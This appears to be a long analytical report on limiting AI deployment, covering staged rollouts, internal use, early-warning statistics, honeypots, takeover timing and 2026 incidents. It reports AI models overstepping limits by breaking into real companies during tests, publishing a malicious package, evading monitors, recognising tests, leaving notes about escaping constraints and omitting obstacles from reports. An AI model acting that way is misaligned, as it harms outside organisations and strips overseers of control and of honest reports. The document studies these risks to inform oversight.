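In December 2025, American, Australian and other security agencies published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations, waterworks and factories. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that an AI's model of an industrial process may gradually stop matching the real one, and that AI may bypass safety procedures. The American Hospital Association (2025) summarises the agencies' four principles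 as understanding the risks of AI, checking that there is a good reason to use it, setting up ways to govern and test it, and building safety and security into the system. The second principle is the most relevant to slower integration, because it gives engineers grounds to ask whether a piece of equipment needs AI at all.

In a FedScoop opinion piece, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes stricter checks for American government agencies. His "authority ladder" has three levels. An AI on the first can read approved information and make suggestions. On the second, it can take reversible actions in a restricted environment. On the third, it can take actions such as changing important records or running code in live systems, but only after independent tests of its capabilities and security. The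 agency must also have a way to revoke its access quickly and a rehearsed plan for incidents.

Under Tsipursky's ladder, every agent would come with a statement of what it can access and do, and officials would have to approve any expansion. This would prevent agents from gradually gaining authority that nobody decided to give them. An AI that hides its aims could still pass the tests, so the ability to revoke its access may be more valuable than testing. The ladder does not require agencies to keep enough trained staff to do the work after they revoke an AI's access.

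The European Union has gone further by putting duties on high-risk AI into law, but it has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties, including those for critical infrastructure, will now apply from December 2027. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also gives infrastructure operators more time to become dependent on AI. An operator that has already dismissed the staff who can run its systems manually will find it harder to comply with any rule that requires human control.

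### What delay costs

Slower integration could leave critical systems easier to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic and a group of technology companies began using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, according to POWER's *Project Glasswing*, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system widely used for firewalls. The security company Palo Alto Networks says the fastest AI-assisted attackers now steal data 25 minutes after breaking in, while many utilities take days to install a software fix.

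The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict would not protect critical systems from outside attack. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they point out that attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They list power grids and hospitals among the places with weak defences. A misaligned AI trying to break in from outside would have the same advantage, so keeping AI out of a utility's cyber defence could make takeover easier.

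An AI can help defend a grid without operating it. It can search for flaws in a copy of the control software, or test a new procedure on a "digital twin", a simulation with no connection to the real grid. Staff can then check its findings and make any changes themselves. This is slower than letting the AI make the changes, and a utility with few engineers may struggle to keep up.

Defensive tools that run inside the real network require more caution. Sandia National Laboratories has developed one that detects and locates cyber threats with 95% accuracy, according to the US Department of Energy. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* quotes the manager of the research programme warning that new software may give attackers another way in. Even 95% accuracy may be too low for automatic action. If 100 of every 100,000 events are attacks, and the tool correctly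 classifies 95% of both attacks and harmless events, it would raise 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. If it disconnected equipment at every alarm, about 98% of the disconnections would be mistakes.

Delay also deprives people of useful services. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A second kind of AI, which moved electricity use to cheaper times of day, had little effect on prices but improved reserves. A third, which controlled wind turbines, saved almost nothing. An operator could reasonably adopt the first and leave out the third.

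An AI that adjusts the heating in one office block poses little danger, but one that controls ten thousand buildings could turn on the heating in all of them at once and overload the grid. The grid company could prevent this and still keep most of the benefit by capping how much any one AI can change total demand within a few minutes, and enforcing the cap with equipment the AI cannot access.

A gradual transition can cause trouble too. RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a power grid in which only some operators had AI. Those operators had a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to understand and respond to their unexpected moves. As more operators gained AI, the whole grid began to perform worse. If real operators behave like the simulated ones, neighbouring grid companies should coordinate when they introduce AI and which actions they let it take, even if the most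 eager company has to wait.

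## Staged rollout and the models used before release

An AI model's developer decides who can use it before operators of critical systems decide when to adopt it. In a staged rollout, the developer gives access to one group of users at a time. It measures how the model and its safeguards perform with each group, then decides whether to admit more people, wait or withdraw access.

Developers measure different things in a limited release depending on which risks worry them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview of three models, meant to test whether the company's safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest customers could still do their work. These aims conflict because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaws in a program, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will sometimes block the defender. OpenAI had already used more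 than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one AI chip working for about 80 years, on automated searches for jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards), but those searches could not show how often the safeguards would interfere with ordinary work.

Whether a developer can withdraw access to a model depends mainly on where the model runs. The developer can switch it off for everyone if it runs only on servers the developer controls, but cannot undo the release once users have downloaded the weights.

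### From restricted to general access

OpenAI's GPT-2, which could continue text in fairly fluent English, was an early and well-known staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and false news. It published bigger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse, and the largest in November. Anyone could download the published versions, so OpenAI could delay the next release but could not recall copies people already had.

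Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In early April the company gave the model to about 50 organisations for security work, and on June 2 it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that he thought the risks were credible and that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

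Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. The existing partners got Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted. The public got Fable 5 on June 9, with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a filter detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

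On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough. The two statements may be compatible, since on June 2 Anthropic was referring to safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it admitted that Fable 5's would block many harmless requests. But a developer has a lot of room to decide when it has met a condition like "robust enough".

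The US government largely controlled the pace of GPT-5.6's rollout. At its request, OpenAI began on June 26 with a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026), and told officials who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. They then approved a broad release, which began on July 9. This process went beyond the voluntary reviews in an executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2.

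| Model | Restricted access began | General access began | Interval | How the public version differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | About nine months | Same full model, after smaller versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | Early April 2026 | June 9, 2026 | About nine weeks | Newer model, with Opus 4.8 answering risky requests |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 days | Same three models; OpenAI planned to refine the safeguards |

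The intervals get shorter, but three cases are too few to show a trend, and they are not quite alike. The Fable 5 interval starts with an earlier model and ends with a release that Anthropic had to withdraw after three days. If it is measured to July 1, when access resumed, the interval is about twelve weeks.

A rollout can be slow because the developer lacks computing capacity rather than out of caution. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, so it planned to include the model in its subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it until it had more capacity.

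### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer.

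Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that if such a narrow failure justified a recall, AI companies would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

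A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The published evidence suggests this bypass was not very dangerous, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government, particularly about access by foreign nationals, which is what the order had restricted.

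The episode shows that a company can withdraw a model from a very large number of people at short notice. The conditions were favourable, though, because customers had only had three days to become dependent on Fable 5 and Anthropic's older models were still available. Withdrawing a model that had helped run hospitals for two years would be much harder. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted some use inside the company too.

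### What staging does about takeover

Staging mainly limits misuse by outsiders. Fable 5's filters are meant to stop people with bad intentions from getting the model's help. If the model is misaligned, the bad intentions are its own, and an honest customer might give it the access it needs to act on them.

A restricted preview slightly reduces this danger while it lasts. Twenty partners will probably run fewer copies than the general public and connect them to fewer systems. They may also notice faults. Suppose each of the 20 partners runs 500 sessions a day for 13 days, or 130,000 in total. If the model does something alarming once in every thousand sessions, they will see it about 130 times. If it does so once in every million, they have only about a 12% chance of seeing it. After release, with ten million sessions a day, that rarer behavior would happen about ten times a day.

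Those figures apply to faults that appear at random. A misaligned AI above the concealment threshold could behave well at every step of a rollout, just as it could in a series of minor jobs.

Giving defenders a head start does more against such an AI, because it can no longer use the flaws they repair. By June 2, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching the flaws, so the benefit of a nine-week head start is limited by how many repairs people can install in that time.

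### Models at work before release

A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the first partner gets it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about six weeks before its partners did. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023.

A report published by Apollo Research gives several reasons why internal use could be riskier than public use. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request and which they would not release. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so researchers in a hurry have a reason to weaken them. A public failure also damages a company's reputation and sales, while an internal one may stay private.

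The bigger difference is that an internal model can have access to the company's research systems, which a public user's copy normally lacks. A model that helps build its successor needs some of the code and computing power in the company's research cluster. If it can also change the company's code without a person's approval, it can affect how the successor learns.

Stix and colleagues worry about a scheming AI, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned aims. If a developer used such an AI for research before releasing it, the AI could gather resources and influence without anyone noticing. If each new model then did more of the research on the next, people would do less and less of the work and find the results harder to check.

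In 2025 much of this was conjecture, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that companies had published very little about their internal use of AI. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a more recent Transformer article, reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. In six months, the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold. These figures don't measure how much control the models have, because people may still choose the projects and review the code. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting free of the company's constraints.

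The Hugging Face intrusion shows that staging a public release may do little to reduce the risk from models a company uses internally. On July 9, the day GPT-5.6 Sol became public, OpenAI's agents were already organising on the message board that led to the break-in. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and the rest ran on Sol. The US government's review had delayed public access to Sol by 13 days, but it did not prevent the break-in.

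Slower public release can make internal problems harder to see. If a company keeps its best model internal for a year, outside researchers can only study weaker models during that time, and they depend on the company to report what goes wrong. According to Transformer, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-horizon model had made an unauthorised public post. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly hold back their best models for competitive reasons, and perhaps never release some of them.

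### Testing before internal use

A developer can stage internal deployment too. It might first give a model to a small safety team on isolated machines, then to a few research groups that log everything it does, and then to the rest of the staff. The developer could leave the model's access to its successor's training until last, if it allows it at all. Stix and colleagues recommend testing a model for scheming before internal use begins and setting rules on which employees may use it and for what. They also want a dedicated team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee the decisions.

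Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely. It had not done this with earlier models, and did so because it was worried about damage to its own systems. The model passed, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had been worried about long tasks on networked machines, which were hard to test properly in advance.

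A 24-hour review can hardly show what a model does on the third day of a task. The monitoring found what the review had missed, and this is a good reason to keep an early version's permissions narrow for weeks after it passes review. Anthropic says the final version was greatly improved, though reckless and deceptive behaviour had not completely disappeared.

Other developers have described weaker requirements. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies what testing they require before broad internal deployment. One had formal rules less strict than those for public release, and another had no formal requirements. One company said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after its staff were using the model broadly. These are the companies' own accounts, and some policies may have changed since.

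OpenAI answered that it would add safeguards during development for any model that had reached, or that it expected to reach, the "Critical" level of capability in its safety framework. This rule would not have required extra safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI judged the model's cyber capabilities to be below Critical.

Stricter internal stages would slow research, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind one that does not. OpenAI accepted some of this slowdown when it voluntarily withdrew its long-horizon model from staff for further testing, but the model had already caused trouble by then.

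### Narrow access and concentrated power

Restricting a powerful model to a small group may protect everyone else from misuse, but it also gives that group abilities nobody else has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few executives or officials could use exclusive access to seize power. Someone planning a coup normally needs the help of many people, any of whom may refuse or warn others. AIs that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could do much of that work instead.

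Davidson and colleagues have in mind AIs far more capable than those of 2025, running in very large numbers. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI company will have access to about 10²³ FLOP per second by 2030. A human brain may use between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, so if AIs were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million and ten billion of them.

This danger overlaps with AI takeover. A would-be dictator might use AIs that are secretly misaligned, and stay in power only until they took it from him. He would have given them the weapons and authority that deployment limits are supposed to keep from them.

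Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has them to itself, though they do not conclude that developers should release everything to everyone. Anthropic took a step towards this by sharing Mythos with roughly 200 partners. But a partner that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own software learns nothing about how Anthropic's leaders use it.

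A filtered public version only partly reduces insiders' advantage. Fable 5 gives the public most of what Mythos 5 can do, but its filters block hacking, which Davidson and colleagues consider one of the most useful abilities for a coup. Releasing that ability too would reduce the insiders' advantage further, but it would also help criminals. For such abilities, giving access only to vetted groups looks like the better compromise.

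In a staged rollout, someone has to vet the early customers. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reported. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state alongside company leaders as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so moving the choice of customers from a company to a government does not remove that risk. Officials could favour their allies or shut out critics. Quartz reports that OpenAI and the government were discussing a government stake in the company, which would give the state a financial interest in its own release decisions.

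Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants them to do so through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would make favouritism easier to challenge, but it might be too slow for decisions that currently take two weeks.

Short rollout stages do little to concentrate power, because twenty companies cannot build much of a lasting advantage in 13 days. Even the lead Mythos Preview gave Anthropic looked temporary, since in June the company expected many others to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But Davidson and colleagues think that once AIs are better than people at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. A few months of exclusive use would then give a much larger advantage.

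The worry therefore applies mostly to internal access, which can last longest and which outsiders see least. A company could restrict its best model to a few leaders. That would stop most employees from misusing or stealing it, but Stix and colleagues note that it would leave little meaningful oversight of the leaders. Giving all staff access creates more witnesses but also more opportunities for misuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend security measures that bind even senior executives, and audits that check the models for hidden loyalties. A company could also give outside evaluators access at the first internal step, before most of its employees, so that someone independent of its leaders knows what the model can do and who is using it.

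## What limits do to early warning

Deployment limits make an AI's failures less harmful, but they may also make them rarer and harder to see. A model that does a few hundred tasks a day on an isolated machine can do little damage, but its developer is also unlikely to learn how it would behave elsewhere. If people take misalignment seriously only after a warning shot, preventing small failures could leave them unprepared for a large one.

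### How many tasks it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong at random, once in every million tasks on average. The chance that it does so at least once in n tasks is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Tasks | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 10 |

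A developer who stops after 10,000 tasks will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, and a clean record at that point rules out very little. Even a model that fails once in 3,300 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean tasks. A small preview handling 10,000 tasks a day would take 300 days to reach that number, while a public release handling ten million a day would take about seven hours.

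Failures in a public release may be acceptable if they delete someone's files, but not if they shut down a hospital. Benchmarks can replace only part of the experience gained from a release. Anthropic acknowledged that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark when it described an experiment in which Claude worked on fixing alignment failures.

A failure gives early warning only if someone notices it. If one task in a million fails and reviewers recognise only one failure in ten, they have a 63% chance of recognising at least one failure across ten million tasks. Campus Technology reports that, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every workload in which models used tools. Running more tasks in an unmonitored workload provides no extra warning, even though more failures occur.

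An AI that hides its aims does not fail at random, so watching it do ten million ordinary tasks may reveal no more than watching it do ten thousand. Honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, might catch it, but only if it mistakes them for real ones. Suppose a developer stages 1,000 honeypots. If the AI has a 99% chance of recognising each one, about ten will fool it on average. If it has a 99.9% chance, an average of one will fool it, and there is a 37% chance that none will.

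Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests and evading monitors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026. The model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both results make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety, though neither shows that it has aims to hide.

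### Learning from wide release

OpenAI has long favoured "iterative deployment", releasing models widely and in small steps. Users put a model in situations that testers would not think of, and there are far more users than any test could include. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse than those people have already dealt with. The developer can fix them before the next step, while everyone else gets time to adapt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company builds for safety at every step and shares what it learns with society.

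OpenAI makes a related argument in a cybersecurity plan. Criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier models, and many organisations run old or badly patched software. OpenAI therefore rejects both unrestricted release and restricting the strongest cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. If only fifty organisations have a model, the thousands of others that need to defend themselves learn nothing about using it.

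Public use may not reveal a failure, because the public may not be using the model in the form that fails. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by Claude models that the company was testing without its usual safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. If so, millions of public sessions would have given little sign of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, in tests the public never saw.

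Iterative deployment is also much better at finding accidental faults than deliberate deception, and it gives a misaligned AI more to work with.

Developers can get some of the early warning that large-scale deployment provides by simulating it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour this way, using traffic from the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. A simulation can cover many realistic tasks without affecting anyone outside it, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

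A barrier can preserve a warning if it records what it blocks. Suppose an agent tries to open a forbidden connection and fails. If the attempt sets off an alarm, the agent's developer learns that the agent was willing to break the rule, and nobody is harmed. Without a record, the barrier still prevents the harm, but the developer doesn't find out about the attempt.

But the records have to be complete. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

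### Why a misaligned AI might act too early

A misaligned AI that accurately judges its chances of taking over may wait while tight limits are in place, giving people no warning. But an AI that has reasons to hurry, or that misjudges its chances, might act anyway and give people some warning.

An AI may expect its developer to retrain or replace it. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 2026, began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. At that pace, an AI that wanted to wait a year for a better opportunity to take over would have to expect its aims to survive several replacements.

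An AI's abilities may also be uneven. A takeover would require many different skills, and an AI that is very good at breaking into computers might be poor at predicting how people would respond. Success at the first part of a plan could make it overconfident about the rest.

Even an AI with balanced abilities could misjudge its chances, since it cannot practise a takeover. Suppose the takeover threshold is 100 points on some capability scale, and each misaligned AI estimates the threshold with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. The lowest of five independent estimates will average about 88, and the lowest of a hundred will average about 75. The AI with the lowest estimate acts first, so the more AIs there are, the more premature the first attempt is likely to be. If models gain 15 points a year, an attempt at 75 points comes 20 months before a model reaches the real threshold.

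Having more AIs would produce more early takeover attempts, and so more warnings, only if the AIs' estimates of their chances of success were independent. A thousand copies of one model would share most of their errors, so they might produce hardly more early attempts than a single copy. A cap on copies may therefore prevent few of these warnings. Replacing many independently developed models with one company's model would prevent more.

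Limits may not stop an overconfident AI from attempting a takeover, but they make the attempt more likely to fail. A failed attempt can serve as a warning shot if people recognise it, but they might mistake a clumsy one for a software fault. An AI might also refuse to act until it thinks success is almost certain, in which case it could overestimate its chances considerably and still win.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed

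The known incidents of 2026 show how failures come to light, though none looks like an attempted takeover. Anthropic began reviewing its cyber tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It checked 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

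Anthropic had assigned the models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. It told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about how the machines were set up.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

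Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack, and wrong. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

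The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported what happened in the simulated-network test described earlier, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, involving both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Constellation Research, 2026).

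| Case | Limit in place | Who noticed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | A statement that there was no internet access, which was false | Anthropic, on July 24 | Misconfigured test, then overzealous pursuit of the task |
| Mythos 5 publishes a package | The same false statement | The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour; Anthropic traced it to Claude on July 24 | Misconfigured test and overzealous pursuit of the task |
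| Research model breaks into an application | The same false statement | Anthropic, on July 24 | Misconfigured test; the model stopped, but late |
| UK institute's tests | Instructions only, with internet access switched on | The institute, during its own testing | Overzealous pursuit of the task, with unclear boundaries |

The institute recorded about one unsanctioned action for every six runs, compared with one bad run in 23,500 for Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and several actions may have come from the same run. But most of Anthropic's cyber tests have no internet connection, and the difference is about what one would expect if barriers suppress this kind of failure. The institute learned much more per run, but doing so meant letting the models act against outsiders.

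The victims were not a reliable source of warnings either. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular said it was still running its own investigation.

Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal, and at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the details largely support it. According to Fortune (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have partly blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A model can learn to earn them in ways its developers did not want, such as cheating or causing harm. This training could produce an AI that goes much too far in pursuing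 its assigned task, without any secret plan.

The misconfigured tests only partly excuse the models' behaviour. Opus 4.7 continued after it knew the truth, and Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. In a later, harsher assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target this behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules.

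This is a bad sign for early warning. These models were not trying to hide anything from Anthropic, and an audit that missed a fault in them would be even less likely to find one that a model was concealing.

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest of its three models was the one that stopped, but noted that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The ability to tell a real system from a simulated one can help a well-aligned model avoid hurting people, but it can also let a misaligned model behave well only in tests.

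eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Meta has also disclosed that a model reached real organisations during an evaluation. The problem is therefore not confined to one company's mistakes. Anthropic's case also shows that one visible failure can uncover others. If OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their sandbox in July, Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents until much later.

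Agreeing in advance on what counts as a warning could help people respond to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and grades the situation from level 0 to level 5. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.

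The 2026 incidents are hard to place on this scale. Claude's break-ins began in controlled tests, which suggests level 1, but affected real companies, which suggests level 4. An official who considered only where the models were running would underestimate the problem.

### Pauses and a shelved model

The companies acted on these warnings. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). It did so because of the Hugging Face intrusion and because Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

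A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules then call for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28.

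Part of OpenAI's response should produce more warnings. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the workloads it covers, according to eWeek. That is expensive, but without monitoring, a developer may not find out about a break-in for months.

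Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after discovering the three incidents, and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped using higher-risk training environments on those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced this on August 31. OODA Loop reports that some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them or improve their monitoring.

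OpenAI's second pause followed the September network failure. It ended on October 1 after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This was a strong response, since the model's conduct had not, as far as is publicly known, led to a disaster.

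But the interruption was short. In October OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to paying ChatGPT users and developers, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra also meets the Critical threshold, but Help Net Security reports that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to disclose its limitations honestly. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17.

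OpenAI's safety report says GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1. But as thezvi points out, similar scores may mean that safety is falling behind if the model is more capable and can more easily recognise the tests.

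### Overhang

OpenAI kept getting better at building models while it held one back. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a small example of what worries some critics of limits. If a limit stops people from using stronger AI but doesn't stop developers from building it, unreleased capabilities accumulate and may arrive all at once when someone lifts the limit.

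Suppose released models are 5 points below the concealment threshold, the takeover threshold is 20 points above the concealment threshold, and the best models gain 15 points a year. With regular releases, the public would have 16 months with models that can hide their aims but cannot yet take over. If developers instead withhold every new model for two years and then release their best one, the public would go from a model that visibly misbehaves to one 30 points higher, which is 5 points past the takeover threshold.

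Pausing development as well makes the jump smaller but may not prevent it. Researchers can keep finding better training methods, and companies can keep buying chips. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, reaching the same performance would take an eighth as many chips. He expects research to slow during a real pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

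Carlsmith lists overhang as one way restraint could do harm, because the accumulated progress could hit a society that has not adapted to it. But he argues that it is misleading to picture restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes as before. He prefers rules that keep applying at each new level of capability and give developers a realistic way to satisfy them and move to the next level.

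In the worked example, developers could release the accumulated 30 points in six steps of 5 points, with a month of observation after each. Four of the six models would then fall in the gap between the thresholds, where people could study them before any model reached the takeover threshold. Developers could also grant permissions in stages, for instance by letting a new model read a company's records for a month before allowing it to change them. A staged release is much slower than lifting the limit in a day, but faster than building the capability from the start.

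Developers can also study stronger models while withholding them from the public. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6.1 Astra and found faults in it without releasing it. Operators of critical systems can use the time to repair software and train staff, which would make a later jump in AI capability less dangerous.

The reply works only if the people who impose a limit also decide when to lift it. Carlsmith calculates that, at the eight-month rate, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A leader who expects this has a strong reason to skip the small steps and release everything at once.

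## Which limits companies and governments have adopted

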